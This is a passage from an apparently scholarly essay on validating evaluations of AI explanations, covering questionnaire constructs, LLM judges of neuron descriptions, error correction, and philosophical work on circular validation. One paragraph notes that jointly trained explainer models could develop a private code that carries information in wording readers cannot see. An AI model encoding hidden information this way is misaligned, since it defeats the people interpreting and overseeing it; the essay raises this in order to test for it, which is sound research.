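| Persuasiveness | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.21 |
| Cognitive load | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.35 | – |

Every construct has acceptable reliability, with an alpha of at least 0.71. But five of the six are nearly indistinguishable, and only cognitive load, the mental effort an explanation requires, is clearly distinct. A second check, the heterotrait–monotrait ratio, gives the same result. It divides the average correlation between questions from different constructs by the typical correlation between questions from the same construct, and values above about 0.9 suggest that two constructs may not be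 distinct. For satisfaction and understandability, the ratio is 0.99. If the questions within each set have similar loadings, a satisfaction question correlates at about 0.72 with an understandability question and about 0.75 with another satisfaction question.

Naveed and colleagues kept the six constructs separate anyway because each set of questions was reliable and had a sufficient AVE, and because earlier research treats the constructs as conceptually distinct and useful for design.

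The first reason does not support the decision. If all five sets measured only a general liking for one type of explanation, each set would still be internally consistent. Swapping questions between satisfaction and understandability would then barely change either alpha. The other reason explains why someone would want to measure trust and understanding separately, since a person can trust a system without understanding it, but it provides no evidence that these questions do so.

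Naveed and colleagues rightly treat the ranking of the constructs as provisional and rest their main conclusion on the overall preference, which the overlap does not undermine. But they say that each dimension "independently" favoured the new explanations. The five overlapping constructs correlate so highly that their results are close to one result reported five times, and only cognitive load adds much information.

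There is a better defence than the two they give. Participants compared the same two types of explanation each time, and most of them strongly preferred one type. They may have marked the same side for every question even though they could tell the qualities apart. A researcher could test this with explanations that should push the qualities in different directions. For example, a clear explanation that a detector judges reviews by their punctuation should increase understanding and reduce trust. If both scores still rose together, the questionnaire could not separate understanding from trust.

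Until such a test succeeds, it is safer to report one score for general approval and another for cognitive load. Liedeker and colleagues made a similar choice. Their five rating questions had an alpha of 0.88, and a single component accounted for 74.1% of the variance, so they averaged the five into one score, which they interpret as perceived explanation quality. But one question was about the accuracy of the model's prediction rather than the explanation, so the score may partly reflect people's general attitude to the system.

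### What a trust score can measure

A trust questionnaire also needs evidence linking what people say to whether they follow the system. The meal experiment allows a rough check. The question had only two answers, so anyone who answered wrongly when the AI was wrong had agreed with it. With ingredient lists, people agreed with 81% of the right recommendations and 52% of the wrong ones. With similar meals, the figures were 78% and 37%. Since three quarters of the recommendations were right, people agreed with about 74% of all recommendations with ingredient lists and 68% with similar meals. They also reported more trust with ingredient lists, which is consistent with their behaviour.

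The trust ratings may therefore have measured trust reasonably well, although one comparison between two types of explanation is weak evidence. They would still have been a bad guide for choosing between the explanations. A good explanation should increase agreement with right recommendations and reduce agreement with wrong ones. Agreement was 41 points higher for right recommendations than for wrong ones with similar meals, and 29 points higher with the ingredient lists, which people trusted more.

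## Validating language models as judges of explanations

Experiments with people are too slow for explaining a network's internal parts one by one, since even GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has 307,200 neurons in its largest version. Researchers therefore use language models to write short descriptions of neurons and to judge those descriptions, and the models used as judges also need validating.

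### Predicting activations from a description

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the loop that most later work has adapted:

1. Run the network on many texts and record the neuron's activation on each token, which is a word or part of a word.
2. Show GPT-4 some of the texts that activate the neuron most, and ask for a short description of what the neuron responds to.
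3. Give a model the description and some texts without their activations, and ask it to predict the activation on each token. This model is called the simulator.
4. Compare the predictions with the real activations.

The score is the correlation between the two lists. Oikarinen and colleagues write it as

score = (1/n) Σ (aᵢ − μₐ)(cᵢ − μ_c) / (σₐσ_c),

where aᵢ is the real activation on token i, cᵢ is the predicted one, and μ and σ are the means and standard deviations. For example, if the real activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 8 and 10, and the simulator predicts 0, 2, 10 and 8, the score is 0.93.

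According to OpenAI's announcement of the same title, GPT-4's descriptions scored at least 0.8 for just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, or about 0.3%, and the vast majority scored poorly. Scores rose when GPT-4 looked for counterexamples and revised its descriptions, and when a more capable model wrote them.

### What the real activations can check

The score compares the simulator's predictions with the network's actual activations, so a bias toward favorable judgments cannot raise it. If the simulator misreads a description, its predictions will usually fit the activations less well. A high score on new texts is therefore fairly good evidence that the description contains information about when the neuron is active. A low score is harder to interpret, because the description may be wrong or the simulator may have failed to apply it.

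The choice of texts has no such reference point. EleutherAI, a research group, points out that simulation scoring can give high scores to descriptions that are too broad. Suppose a neuron is active on "stop" only in certain contexts. If the description mentions only "stop", the simulator will predict activity on every "stop", and the correlation will still be high if the sample contains few uses of the word where the neuron is inactive. Bills and colleagues used top-and-random sampling, which has this weakness. Oikarinen and colleagues add that the texts used for scoring must differ from those used for writing the description, or descriptions that fit only the original examples will score well.

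The simulator's reading of the description has no independent check either. *Sparse Transformer* (2026), which presents a language model designed to have interpretable neurons, used GPT-4o-mini both to write the descriptions and to simulate neurons from them. The paper reports an average score of 0.866 for 100 neurons, with 20 new texts for each, compared with 0.667 for an ordinary model of the same width. This comparison is informative because GPT-4o-mini did both tasks for both models. But GPT-4o-mini may understand its own phrases in a way that other readers do not, and only a different reader could reveal this.

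Joint training makes this problem worse. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to turn a list of activations into text and another to rebuild the activations from the text. The rebuilt activations can be compared exactly with the originals, but nothing in the training explicitly rewards faithful text. The two models could in principle develop a private code, much as a selector can encode its decision in the position of a highlight. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the texts became more informative during training, and used independent methods to check what the texts suggested about the model. A further test would be to paraphrase the text. If the second model can no longer rebuild the activations, the information was in the wording rather than the meaning.

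Even a perfect match between predicted and real activations doesn't show how a neuron affects the output. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) retested GPT-4's descriptions by checking whether each neuron was active on all and only the texts that mentioned the concept described, and whether intervening on the neuron affected how the network used that concept. Even the descriptions in which GPT-4 was most confident had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect on how the network used the concepts.

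### Judges that give a rating

A simpler method is to show a language model an explanation and ask for a rating from 1 to 10. That rating is the score, and the judge makes no predictions that could be checked against real activations, so leniency or a preference for fluent prose can raise the score directly. If the judge sees only the input, the output and the explanation, it can't assess faithfulness, just as a person asked to approve a heatmap can't.

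One might also expect a judge to prefer its own writing. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, a paper on the evaluation of AI agents, cites research which found that self-preference and a preference for related models are large enough to distort rankings of agents. That research does not show how large either bias is for explanations, but a small experiment can measure them. Two models each write a set of explanations, and both models rate both sets. Suppose the average ratings are:

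| | Explanations by A | Explanations by B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| Judge B | 7.2 | 7.4 |

Judge A rates its own explanations 1.0 higher than B's, while judge B rates A's explanations 0.2 lower than its own, so the gaps differ by 1.2. A difference in quality between the two sets would not produce this result, because it would affect both judges' ratings, and neither would one judge being more generous overall. The 1.2 is the sum of the two models' self-preference. The table cannot show how much belongs to each, but human ratings of the same explanations could.

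The same design works for simulation scores, but the result means something different. If each model predicts activations better from its own descriptions, those descriptions depend partly on an interpretation that other models do not share.

### Agreement with people and between models

Researchers usually measure agreement between judges with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of cases on which two judges agree and pₑ is the share expected by chance. Caban reports a comparison of automated graders by a researcher named Gurram in which two human annotators had a kappa of 0.835 with each other. A single GPT-4o-mini judge reached 0.567 against the human labels, and a panel of three language models reached only 0.432. A program that searched for matching text reached 0.049, hardly better than chance. More judges did not help here, as one would expect if the extra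 judges were worse or made the same mistakes.

Caban's study shows that agreement between raters depends heavily on the question. Caban and three language models from different companies each coded 55 papers on evaluation. Krippendorff's alpha for the four raters was 0.834 when they identified which agreement statistic a paper had computed, but 0.536 when they judged whether that statistic suited the paper's design. One of the models agreed with Caban at 0.750 on the first question and 0.412 on the second. The study had only one human rater, so it cannot show how well models agree with experts in general.

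Neither set of figures concerns explanations, but the contrast between the two questions probably applies to them too. A judge can answer "Does this text mention a loud noise?" from the text alone, whereas "Is this a good explanation?" also requires the judge to decide what counts as good. This is another reason to prefer a method that asks a model many small factual questions and computes the score from the answers.

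### Testing a judge before relying on it

The first requirement is a random sample of cases with human labels. For neurons, people should label whether each text fits a description, such as "loud noises", because they cannot see directly whether the description is right for the neuron. The tester then computes the correlation between these labels and the real activations. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) did this with paid online workers for neurons in image networks. It found ways to choose inputs and combine ratings that cut the cost about 40-fold, but it warns that such workers often make errors. They may favour simple descriptions over ones that need specialist knowledge, so a judge with that knowledge could appear wrong when it is right.

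The tester should also plant bad explanations. Swapping the descriptions of two neurons is an easy test, and replacing "dogs" with "animals" in a description is a harder one. For a judge that gives ratings, the most useful test pairs wrong explanations that read well with correct ones that read badly.

Networks with random weights provide another kind of plant. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes how several popular methods produce plausible explanations of such networks. The title refers to an experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found responses to human emotions in a dead fish. A high simulation score for a random network need not be an error, because a neuron with random weights may still respond to particular words. But it is a baseline for what a description can score when the network has learned nothing, and descriptions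 of a trained network should score clearly higher.

Running the judge several times shows how much its verdicts vary by chance, which was the problem with the LLM-based score that Li and colleagues rejected, but it cannot reveal a stable bias. In Caban's study, the models repeated their own answers to the factual question 95% to 100% of the time, including the model whose agreement with Caban was only 0.750. Using judges from different companies is more likely to expose such a bias, although they may share mistakes learned from similar training data.

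Making the judge quote the passage that supports each verdict also helps, because a program can check the quotation. When Caban did this, 8% to 10% of the quotations did not appear in the paper the model was coding, though the verdicts they were meant to support may still have been right.

### Correcting an estimate for the judge's errors

A judge with known errors can still be useful. Dell and Rambachan explain that a random sample of human labels supports valid estimates however a model's labels are biased, because researchers can measure the errors instead of making assumptions about them.

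Suppose a judge accepts 7,500 of 10,000 neuron descriptions, or 75%. Experts then check a random 200, using human labels of the texts and a fixed cut-off for the correlation:

| | Experts: correct | Experts: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 114 | 32 | 146 |
| Judge rejects | 6 | 48 | 54 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

The judge accepted 73% of the sample, but only 60% was correct, so it overstated the share by 13 points. The corrected estimate for all 10,000 is

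0.75 + (0.60 − 0.73) = 0.62.

The 95% margin of error is about 6 points. The uncorrected 75% has no sampling error because the judge assessed every description, so it looks far more trustworthy than it is.

The example also shows that a mediocre judge can add little. The judge agrees with the experts on 81% of the sample, with a kappa of 0.58, close to the figure for GPT-4o-mini in Gurram's comparison. The 200 expert labels alone would give an estimate of 60% with a margin of error of 7 points. Adding the judge's 10,000 verdicts narrows that margin only about as much as 75 more expert labels would.

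Another correction uses the judge's error rates. It accepted 95% of the correct descriptions (114 of 120) and 40% of the wrong ones (32 of 80). If it accepts a share q of some other set, the estimated share of correct descriptions in that set is

p = (q − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40).

If the judge accepts 85% of the descriptions from a new method, the estimated share of correct descriptions, p, is 0.82. This estimate needs no new expert labels, but it assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same. If the new method's descriptions are more persuasive, so that the judge accepts 60% of the wrong ones, the true share is only 0.71. Dell and Rambachan point out that without a random validation sample, an estimate depends on assumptions about how a model behaves in a new setting. A new explanation method is a new setting, so it needs its own sample.

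Neither correction can fix problems in the experts' labels. Caban cites a study in which three certified psychiatrists rated language models' replies about mental health and agreed less than chance would predict, with an alpha of −0.203. When experts disagree that much, their labels can't serve as a standard for correction, so the first task is to define the quality more clearly.

### Whether unreliability compounds

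Automated evaluations often have several stages. Caban argues that their faults multiply, and proposes

V_total ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃,

where V₁ is the validity of the tasks, V₂ is how well simulated users match real ones, and V₃ is the validity of the judgment. If the stages lose 30%, 20% and 25% of the valid signal, no more than 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.42 remains. Caban presents this as a heuristic and not as a theorem.

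The warning is justified, but the product is not a reliable upper limit. Suppose each V is the share of cases that a stage handles correctly, and a result is sound only if all three stages are correct. If the errors are independent, 42% of the results are sound. If the stages fail on the same cases as far as possible, 70% are sound, and if they fail on different cases, only 25% are. Shared errors can therefore preserve more of the signal than the formula allows. But Caban is right that when related models check one another, shared errors make each stage look better than it is.

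The three quantities are also on different scales. V₁ is based on a distance between distributions, V₂ on a correlation-like coefficient, and V₃ on agreement beyond chance. In the worked example, the same judge could contribute 0.81 to the product using simple agreement or 0.58 using kappa. Caban could not calculate the product for any of five benchmark set-ups because none had a suitable figure for the last stage.

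Simulation scoring should detect bad descriptions, so a bad description is not a fault in the evaluation. The choice of texts and the simulator's reading can distort the result. An auditor can measure their combined error, without assuming anything about whether the errors multiply, by comparing the final scores with scores from human labels on a random sample of texts, as in the worked correction.

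### Counting a neuron's jobs

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) argues that neurons are much easier to understand than most researchers had believed. It estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model, roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive or negative activations) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. The 2023 project that introduced simulation scoring found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Models and tools have changed since then, and the two percentages measure different things.

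The 90% figure comes from what Cammarata calls preliminary audits, and there is no check on the number of jobs comparable to a correlation with real activations. The activations show which texts a neuron responds to, but not whether those texts reflect one job or two. One neuron in the essay first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself". Cammarata treats this as a single job that grew, but another judge could count the spelling and the phrase as two unrelated jobs. Cammarata acknowledges that the figure depends on how one treats weak activations and on what counts as "one thing", and regards it as a rough indication.

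The essay also describes a judging error in which a tool reported unrelated jobs for a neuron that responds to the *Titanic*. The tool used only the preceding text, so it missed that the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". Cammarata reports that a closer look at such "unrelated jobs" almost always finds a connection. But checking only those cases can only lower the estimate of how many neurons have unrelated jobs. A fair audit would check the neurons that the tool judged to have a single job just as closely. It could also create false neurons by mixing the texts that activate two unrelated ones, then count how often the tool reports a single job.

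The tests in the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), are tied more closely to the model's measured behavior. The researchers used AI agents to describe neurons in a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given a neuron's description, a judge model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In another test, the researchers switched a neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse, and then put simulated activations in its place. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage. They also used the descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

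These are good tests of whether a description predicts a neuron's behaviour, and the second also tests whether it predicts the neuron's effect on the output. The 95% figure is less impressive when activations are rare. If a neuron is active in one passage in 100, and the judge is right 95% of the time on both active and inactive passages, only about 16% of the passages it marks as active will be active. Random text also contains few passages that resemble the activating ones but leave the neuron inactive, so a description that is too broad can pass.

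None of the three tests measures how many jobs a neuron has. The explanation "recipes and tax forms" could predict a neuron's activity perfectly and still describe two jobs. To count jobs, Tigges and colleagues group the circuits a neuron takes part in. They find that most neurons have either one group of circuits or one group that matters far more than the rest. This supports Cammarata's view but not the 90% figure.

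*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons add two unrelated concepts to the output at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. A neuron that adds only one concept at a time could still do different jobs in different texts. One neuron in the paper promotes the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. A judge who looks at the inputs would probably count two jobs, while one who looks at the output would count one. An automated description of the inputs that activate this neuron does not mention John.

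inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested a related claim on 23 models, namely that a model needs only a small share of its neurons for each token. The share fell as models grew, but the number of neurons needed rose, in one family from about 14,000 to 286,000. This does not bear directly on how many jobs each neuron has. The group has announced a separate labelling study of the 90% claim, and its result will depend on whether the labellers judge a neuron by its inputs, its output or both.

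## Whether an evaluation framework can establish its own adequacy

Every test of a metric relies on a procedure that could itself be wrong. Diagnosticity, for example, measures how often a metric scores the more faithful of two explanations higher, but it gives misleading results when it counts ties as failures. Diagnosticity therefore needs its own test, and that test needs another. This series might never end, it might stop at something nobody has tested, or it might return to an earlier test. If researchers use an evaluation framework (a set of criteria for metrics and the tests that apply them) to certify itself, the series is circular from the first step.

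### The problem of the criterion

This difficulty is much older than research on AI. Chisholm (1982), in *The Problem of the Criterion*, introduces it with a pile of apples. We can separate the good apples from the bad because we already know how good ones look and taste. To sort beliefs in the same way, we need a method for telling true from false. But to check that the method keeps the true beliefs, we must already know which ones are true.

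Chisholm distinguishes two questions, "What do we know?" and "How do we decide whether we know?" Sceptics think we would have to answer each question before the other, so we can answer neither. Methodists start with a general criterion and use it to judge particular beliefs. Particularists start with particular things they believe they know, such as "this is a hand", and look for criteria that fit them.

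Chisholm prefers particularism. He objects that methodists arbitrarily choose a very broad criterion, which may reject good beliefs along with bad ones. The philosopher David Hume, for example, accepted only what derives from sense experience, and ended up unable to say whether physical objects exist. But Chisholm admits that particularists also assume what their opponents deny, and concludes that "we can deal with the problem only by begging the question".

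Both approaches occur in research on explanations. A strict methodist who adopted Pixel-Flipping as the criterion of faithfulness would have to accept random noise as a faithful explanation whenever it scored well. A particularist would conclude that the metric was wrong. Known-answer tests are particularist, and particularists are better off here than in philosophy because they can construct cases whose answers they know. Someone who sets every weight in a small network knows without using a metric that it ignores a certain feature. But they make an assumption when they treat the small network as a guide to large ones.

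### What a circular argument can achieve

Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, examines the simplest argument for trusting our senses. We list many beliefs that people formed by looking, find that, say, 97% of them were true, and conclude that sight is reliable. But checking one of these beliefs, such as that there was a goldfinch outside the window, also requires someone to look. A camera would not avoid this, since someone would have to look at the photograph. Alston calls the argument epistemically circular because, although its conclusion is not one of its premises, we can accept the premises only if we already rely on the source whose reliability the argument is meant to establish.

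Alston claims that an argument can justify the conclusion that our senses are reliable even if its premises come from those senses. If seeing a goldfinch justifies the belief that one is there, unless there is some reason for doubt, then we don't have to show that sight is reliable before we are entitled to the premises. But the argument cannot persuade anyone who doubts their senses, because that person will reject the premises. Alston also writes that we can justify any particular belief, but not every premise behind it, every premise behind those, and so on to the end. *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?* replies that accepting circular justification has worse consequences than Alston thought.

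Even if Alston is right, his defence doesn't much help the developer of a metric. It applies to what he calls basic sources, where any otherwise convincing argument for their reliability has to use premises from the source itself. Sight may be a basic source, but Pixel-Flipping isn't, because we can test it with planted words or handmade networks. A validation study is also meant to persuade people who don't yet trust the metric, and Alston agrees that a circular argument can't do that.

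### Tests that cannot fail

In *Tell Me You Love Me*, Titelbaum retells the philosopher Jonathan Vogel's example of an even less convincing way to check a source. Roxanne has no idea whether her car's fuel gauge works. One day it reads "full", so she concludes that the tank is full, and therefore that the gauge is right. She does this every day, whatever the gauge reads. After many days she concludes that the gauge has never been wrong and must be reliable. Philosophers call this bootstrapping.

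Cohen (2010), in *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification*, gives a similar example about colour vision. Someone holds up coloured cards. You look at the first, think "it looks red, so it is red", and count this as a success for your eyes. You know before the first card appears that you will count every card as a success.

Titelbaum objects that an investigation cannot support a conclusion if it could not have counted against it. He calls an investigation "no-lose" if you start without justification for a claim, know that you will get no evidence against it, and know that you will end up justified in believing it if it is true. He argues that a correct theory of justification cannot allow this, apart from odd cases such as memory loss. In his main example, a king who wants to know whether a jester is a ladies' man orders him to tell true stories of his conquests if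 he has any, and convincing false ones if he has none. Even if every story is true, the king has learned nothing, because he would have heard much the same stories either way.

Philosophers disagree about where the reasoning goes wrong. Vogel would forbid using a rule to justify its own reliability. Cohen replies that this ban would also stop us from concluding that the card is red, since that belief supports the conclusion about our eyes. Douven and Kelp (2013), in *Proper bootstrapping*, argue against another blanket ban and think modest restrictions are enough. Cohen himself thinks no single step is faulty. On his view, anyone entitled to infer "it is red" from "it looks red" was already entitled, before looking, to expect the two to match, so the exercise adds nothing to the justification they began with. On all of these accounts, Roxanne learns nothing about her gauge.

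Cohen adds that the card test could reveal some faults, for instance if one card seemed to change colour as you watched, so passing it is slight evidence that your eyes are reliable. But the test would not reveal a constant error, such as red things always looking green to you, just as repeated runs of a metric do not reveal a stable bias.

Applied to a metric, Roxanne's reasoning would call high-scoring explanations faithful and then report that the metric had found the faithful ones. Nobody would publish the argument in that plain form, but less obvious versions occur. For example, when an explanation method solves a metric, as occlusion solves deletion rank correlation, its perfect score was certain in advance.

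### How much a shared assumption costs

The loss of evidence is easy to calculate. Suppose we think a metric is as likely to be valid as not, so the prior probability is 0.5. A check passes 90% of valid metrics and 30% of invalid ones. If our metric passes, then by Bayes' theorem

P(valid | pass) = (0.5 × 0.90) / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.30) = 0.75.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the check shares the metric's assumption, in which case the metric always passes. Otherwise, a valid metric passes with probability 0.90 and an invalid one with probability 0.30. Overall, a valid metric then passes with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.95, and an invalid one with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.65. If the check always shares the assumption, both always pass.

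| Check | Valid metrics that pass | Invalid metrics that pass | Belief after a pass | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 90% | 30% | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| Shares the assumption half the time | 95% | 65% | 0.59 | 0.125 |
| Always shares the assumption | 100% | 100% | 0.50 | no failure possible |

If the check shares the assumption half the time, a pass provides less than half the gain it did before. A failure is as damaging as before, because the check can fail only when it is independent, but failures become rarer, dropping from 40% of checks to 20%.

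The table also shows why Titelbaum's principle holds for probabilities. Before we run a check, the average of our possible later beliefs, weighted by how likely each is, must equal our present belief. For the independent check,

0.60 × 0.75 + 0.40 × 0.125 = 0.50.

A check can raise our confidence in a framework only if some other result would have lowered it. Our confidence before the check must equal the average of our possible confidence levels afterward, weighted by the probability of each result. If the framework is certain to pass, there is only one possible result, so passing leaves our confidence unchanged.

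Repeating a doubtful check does not establish that a metric is valid. Suppose the check either shares the assumption every time or never does, and we think the two are equally likely. If the metric passes on fresh cases each time, our confidence that it is valid rises from 0.59 after one pass to 0.63 after three, then falls to 0.57 after ten and 0.53 after 20. Even a valid metric should fail an independent check about one time in ten, so a long perfect record suggests that the check would also pass a bad one. Running the check on a metric known to be bad would test this, and would be more useful than another pass.

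### The experimenters' regress

Scientists can face this circle when they build an instrument to detect something new. In *Changing Order* (1985), the sociologist Harry Collins described a dispute over gravitational waves, tiny distortions of space that Einstein's theory predicts. From 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber reported detecting them with large metal bars, but other groups found nothing. Collins used the term "experimenters' regress" for the problem the physicists faced, which was that they had to know the right result to tell whether a detector worked, but needed a working detector to learn the right result.

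*Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider* (Perovic, 2017) summarises the later debate. Collins argued that calibrating an instrument cannot by itself validate its results, so scientists have to break the circle by reaching an agreement that the experiment itself cannot supply. Allan Franklin, a historian and philosopher of physics, replied that calibration is a reasonable way to validate results independently of how anyone interprets them. The physicists calibrated their detectors with electrostatic pulses of known strength, which they could do without deciding whether gravitational waves had ever reached Earth. But they had to assume that a detector responds to a pulse much as it would to a wave, and Collins thought that Weber could have rejected this assumption.

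Franklin's argument gives a stronger reason to test instruments than to trust their results. If a detector misses a strong pulse, its owner must explain the fault, even if nobody knows whether waves exist. But a detector that registers the pulse might still miss real waves that behave differently. Planted words serve the same purpose in tests of explanation metrics, where a failure is also more informative than a success.

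Physicists detected gravitational waves in 2015, using instruments that were far more sensitive than earlier ones and had a different design. Collins (2016), in *Gravitational waves and scientific realism*, observes that it will now be possible "to judge the competence of the experiments by reference to their outcomes". A new detector that misses an event recorded by all the others will count as faulty. Research on AI explanations has no comparable settled results for ordinary models, so known answers still come mainly from cases that researchers construct.

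### Stopping at accepted assumptions

One response to the regress is to stop at assumptions that nobody in the discussion doubts. Alston compares his position with contextualism, which he traces to the philosophers Charles Peirce and John Dewey. On that view, every justification takes some beliefs for granted, but we can question those on another occasion while taking others for granted. Titelbaum describes Crispin Wright's related view that we may trust a few fundamental sources, such as perception, without evidence that they are reliable.

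Any validation has to rest on some unproven assumption. Even if we are entitled to trust our eyes without proof, that does not entitle us to trust a metric such as Pixel-Flipping. An assumption is a better basis if people who doubt the metric accept it too, and would still accept it if the metric failed. The arithmetic of a handmade network meets both conditions. To measure diagnosticity, Chan, Kong and Liang had to assume that LIME's attributions are usually more faithful than random numbers. This assumption is weaker because nobody knows how often it is false.

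Which assumptions people doubt also depends on who takes part. If everyone who evaluates explanations accepts that replacing pixels with static removes information harmlessly, they will see no need to justify that assumption further, even though it is false. Any decision to stop justifying assumptions is therefore provisional, and a published validation should list its assumptions so that others can question them again.

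### Agreement among partly independent checks

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion*, coherentists start with beliefs about both criteria and particular cases, without giving either priority, and adjust each to fit the other until the whole set is consistent and mutually supporting. If a metric fails on a test case, they may revise either one. This is useful because the case is sometimes at fault, as when the supposedly perfect explanations of decision trees were in the wrong units for the infidelity metric.

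The encyclopedia adds that coherentists also seem to beg the question, since they assume from the start that some of their beliefs about cases and criteria are correct. A more practical worry is that beliefs can be consistent but false, as when checks agree only because they all damage the input in the same way.

The value of agreement therefore depends on whether the checks detect different faults. Suppose a metric passes three checks, each of which passes 90% of valid metrics and 30% of invalid ones. If the results are independent, belief in its validity rises from 0.5 to 0.96:

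0.90³ / (0.90³ + 0.30³) = 0.96.

But suppose the three checks detect the same faults, so that any invalid metric that passes one passes them all. Belief then rises only to

0.90³ / (0.90³ + 0.30) = 0.71.

This is slightly less than the 0.75 from a single pass, because the extra checks reject some valid metrics and catch no more invalid ones. Three checks with different weaknesses are far more useful than three similar ones, even if each is no better on its own.

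Coherence among several checks is the most practical answer to the regress in which each check needs another to validate it, because no single check has to be beyond doubt. Agreement supports the framework only if the checks could have disagreed, so anyone who reports agreement should also explain what each check could have detected that the others could not.

### How thermometers improved without a true thermometer

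Cronbach and Meehl used the thermometer to show that an instrument can surpass the criterion first used to judge it. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher Hasok Chang explains how this happened, through a process he calls epistemic iteration. People accept an imperfect standard, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first.

The first standard for temperature was touch. A simple instrument in which a fluid expands with heat mostly agreed with touch, so people had reason to trust it. They could then use it to find where touch was wrong. If you put one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then both in lukewarm water, it feels cold to the first hand and warm to the second. The fluid stands at a single level in the lukewarm water, and it is easier to believe that the hands are wrong than that the water has two temperatures.

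A temperature scale needs fixed points, which are temperatures that are the same everywhere. Investigators needed a thermometer to check whether water always boils at the same temperature, but they needed a fixed point to mark a reliable scale on the thermometer. An instrument without numbers can still show whether its fluid returns to the same level. Using such instruments, investigators found that the temperature of boiling water varies with the air pressure and the vessel. In 1777 a Royal Society committee recommended using the steam above the water instead, because its temperature was steadier.

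The next problem was how to measure temperatures between the fixed points. Suppose we mark the levels for freezing and boiling water on thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and water, then divide the space between the marks into 100 equal parts. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads about 44 and the water one about 26. At most one of these fluids can expand evenly with temperature, but to find out which, if any, does, we would apparently need to know the true temperature already. Faithfulness metrics raise the same problem, since nobody can check how a score changes with faithfulness without an independent measure of faithfulness.

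In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault found a way to test thermometers without knowing the true temperature. He required that thermometers of the same type agree with one another even when incidental details of their construction changed. Mercury thermometers failed because those made with different kinds of glass differed by several degrees at high temperatures. Air thermometers agreed much better, even when he changed the density of the air inside. Their agreement did not prove that air expands evenly, since thermometers of one type could all share the same error.

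Answering that question first required a theoretical definition of temperature. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, based one on the work that an ideal heat engine could do, which does not depend on any particular substance. He and James Joule then forced gases through a porous plug and measured the slight change in temperature with ordinary thermometers. From the results they could estimate how far an air thermometer departs from the theoretical scale. The corrections were small, so the imperfect thermometers had been good enough to use in estimating their own errors. Chang compares this with wearing his glasses in front of a mirror to see fine scratches on the lenses that he cannot see with the glasses off.

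Stassin and colleagues' comparison of replacement colours in effect applies Regnault's test to Pixel-Flipping. The version that replaces patches passed, and the version that replaces single pixels failed. Passing does not show that the metric measures faithfulness, just as Regnault's results did not show that air expands evenly.

Iteration does not always lead to improvement. Take three metrics like those in the earlier example of shared procedures, with 20% of their variance due to faithfulness and 50% to the network's reaction to damage. A and B do the same kind of damage and have a correlation of 0.7, while C does an unrelated kind and has a correlation of 0.2 with each. A team that wants a better standard might proceed as follows:

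1. Average the three standardised metrics.
2. Give each metric a weight proportional to its correlation with the average.
3. Compute the new weighted average and repeat.

The weight of C, relative to A and B, fell from 1 to 0.74, then to 0.62 and 0.56, and settled at 0.5. It fell because the procedure counted the error shared by A and B as agreement. Faithfulness accounted for 35% of the variance in the first average but only 31% in the last. The best weighting would have given C about 1.6 times the weight of A or B.

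Regnault and Kelvin avoided this because each stage introduced something new, such as different glass, another gas or a theory of heat engines. Re-analysing the same scores adds nothing comparable. Faithfulness may also be unlike temperature. Thermometry succeeded partly because the various fluids responded to a single quantity, whereas faithfulness may be several quantities.

### Measuring without presupposing the law

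The structuralist philosophers Joseph Sneed and Wolfgang Stegmüller asked what makes a measurement circular. Schamoni, Lindner and colleagues (2019) explain the philosophers' answer in *Leveraging Implicit Expert Knowledge for Non-Circular Machine Learning in Sepsis Prediction*, using Stegmüller's example of a seesaw. By the law of the lever, the board balances when weight times distance from the pivot is the same on both sides. A 60 kg adult sitting 1 m from the pivot balances a 30 kg child sitting 2 m from it on the other side, because both products are 60.

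To test the law, we measure the distances with a tape and the weights with scales. But if our only scales are beam balances, which are themselves small seesaws, each weighing assumes that the law holds for the balance. We would have to assume the law in one case to test it in another. Structuralists would then call weight "theoretical" with respect to the law. In practice, we can avoid this by using a procedure that does not presuppose the law, such as weighing with a spring scale.

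A spring scale also depends on assumptions, for example that the spring stretches the same amount each time we hang the same object on it. The condition requires only that the measurement not depend on the law under test. This makes the regress more manageable, because we can test the assumptions about springs without a seesaw.

The condition is stricter than necessary if the aim is only to find errors. Suppose the true rule were weight times the *square* of the distance. A beam balance with equal arms would still weigh people correctly, because equal distances cancel out. With the adult at 1 m and the child at 2 m, the products would be 60 and 120, so the board would tip, showing that the law of the lever was wrong. The balance relies on the law only for equal arms, so a test with unequal distances can still fail.

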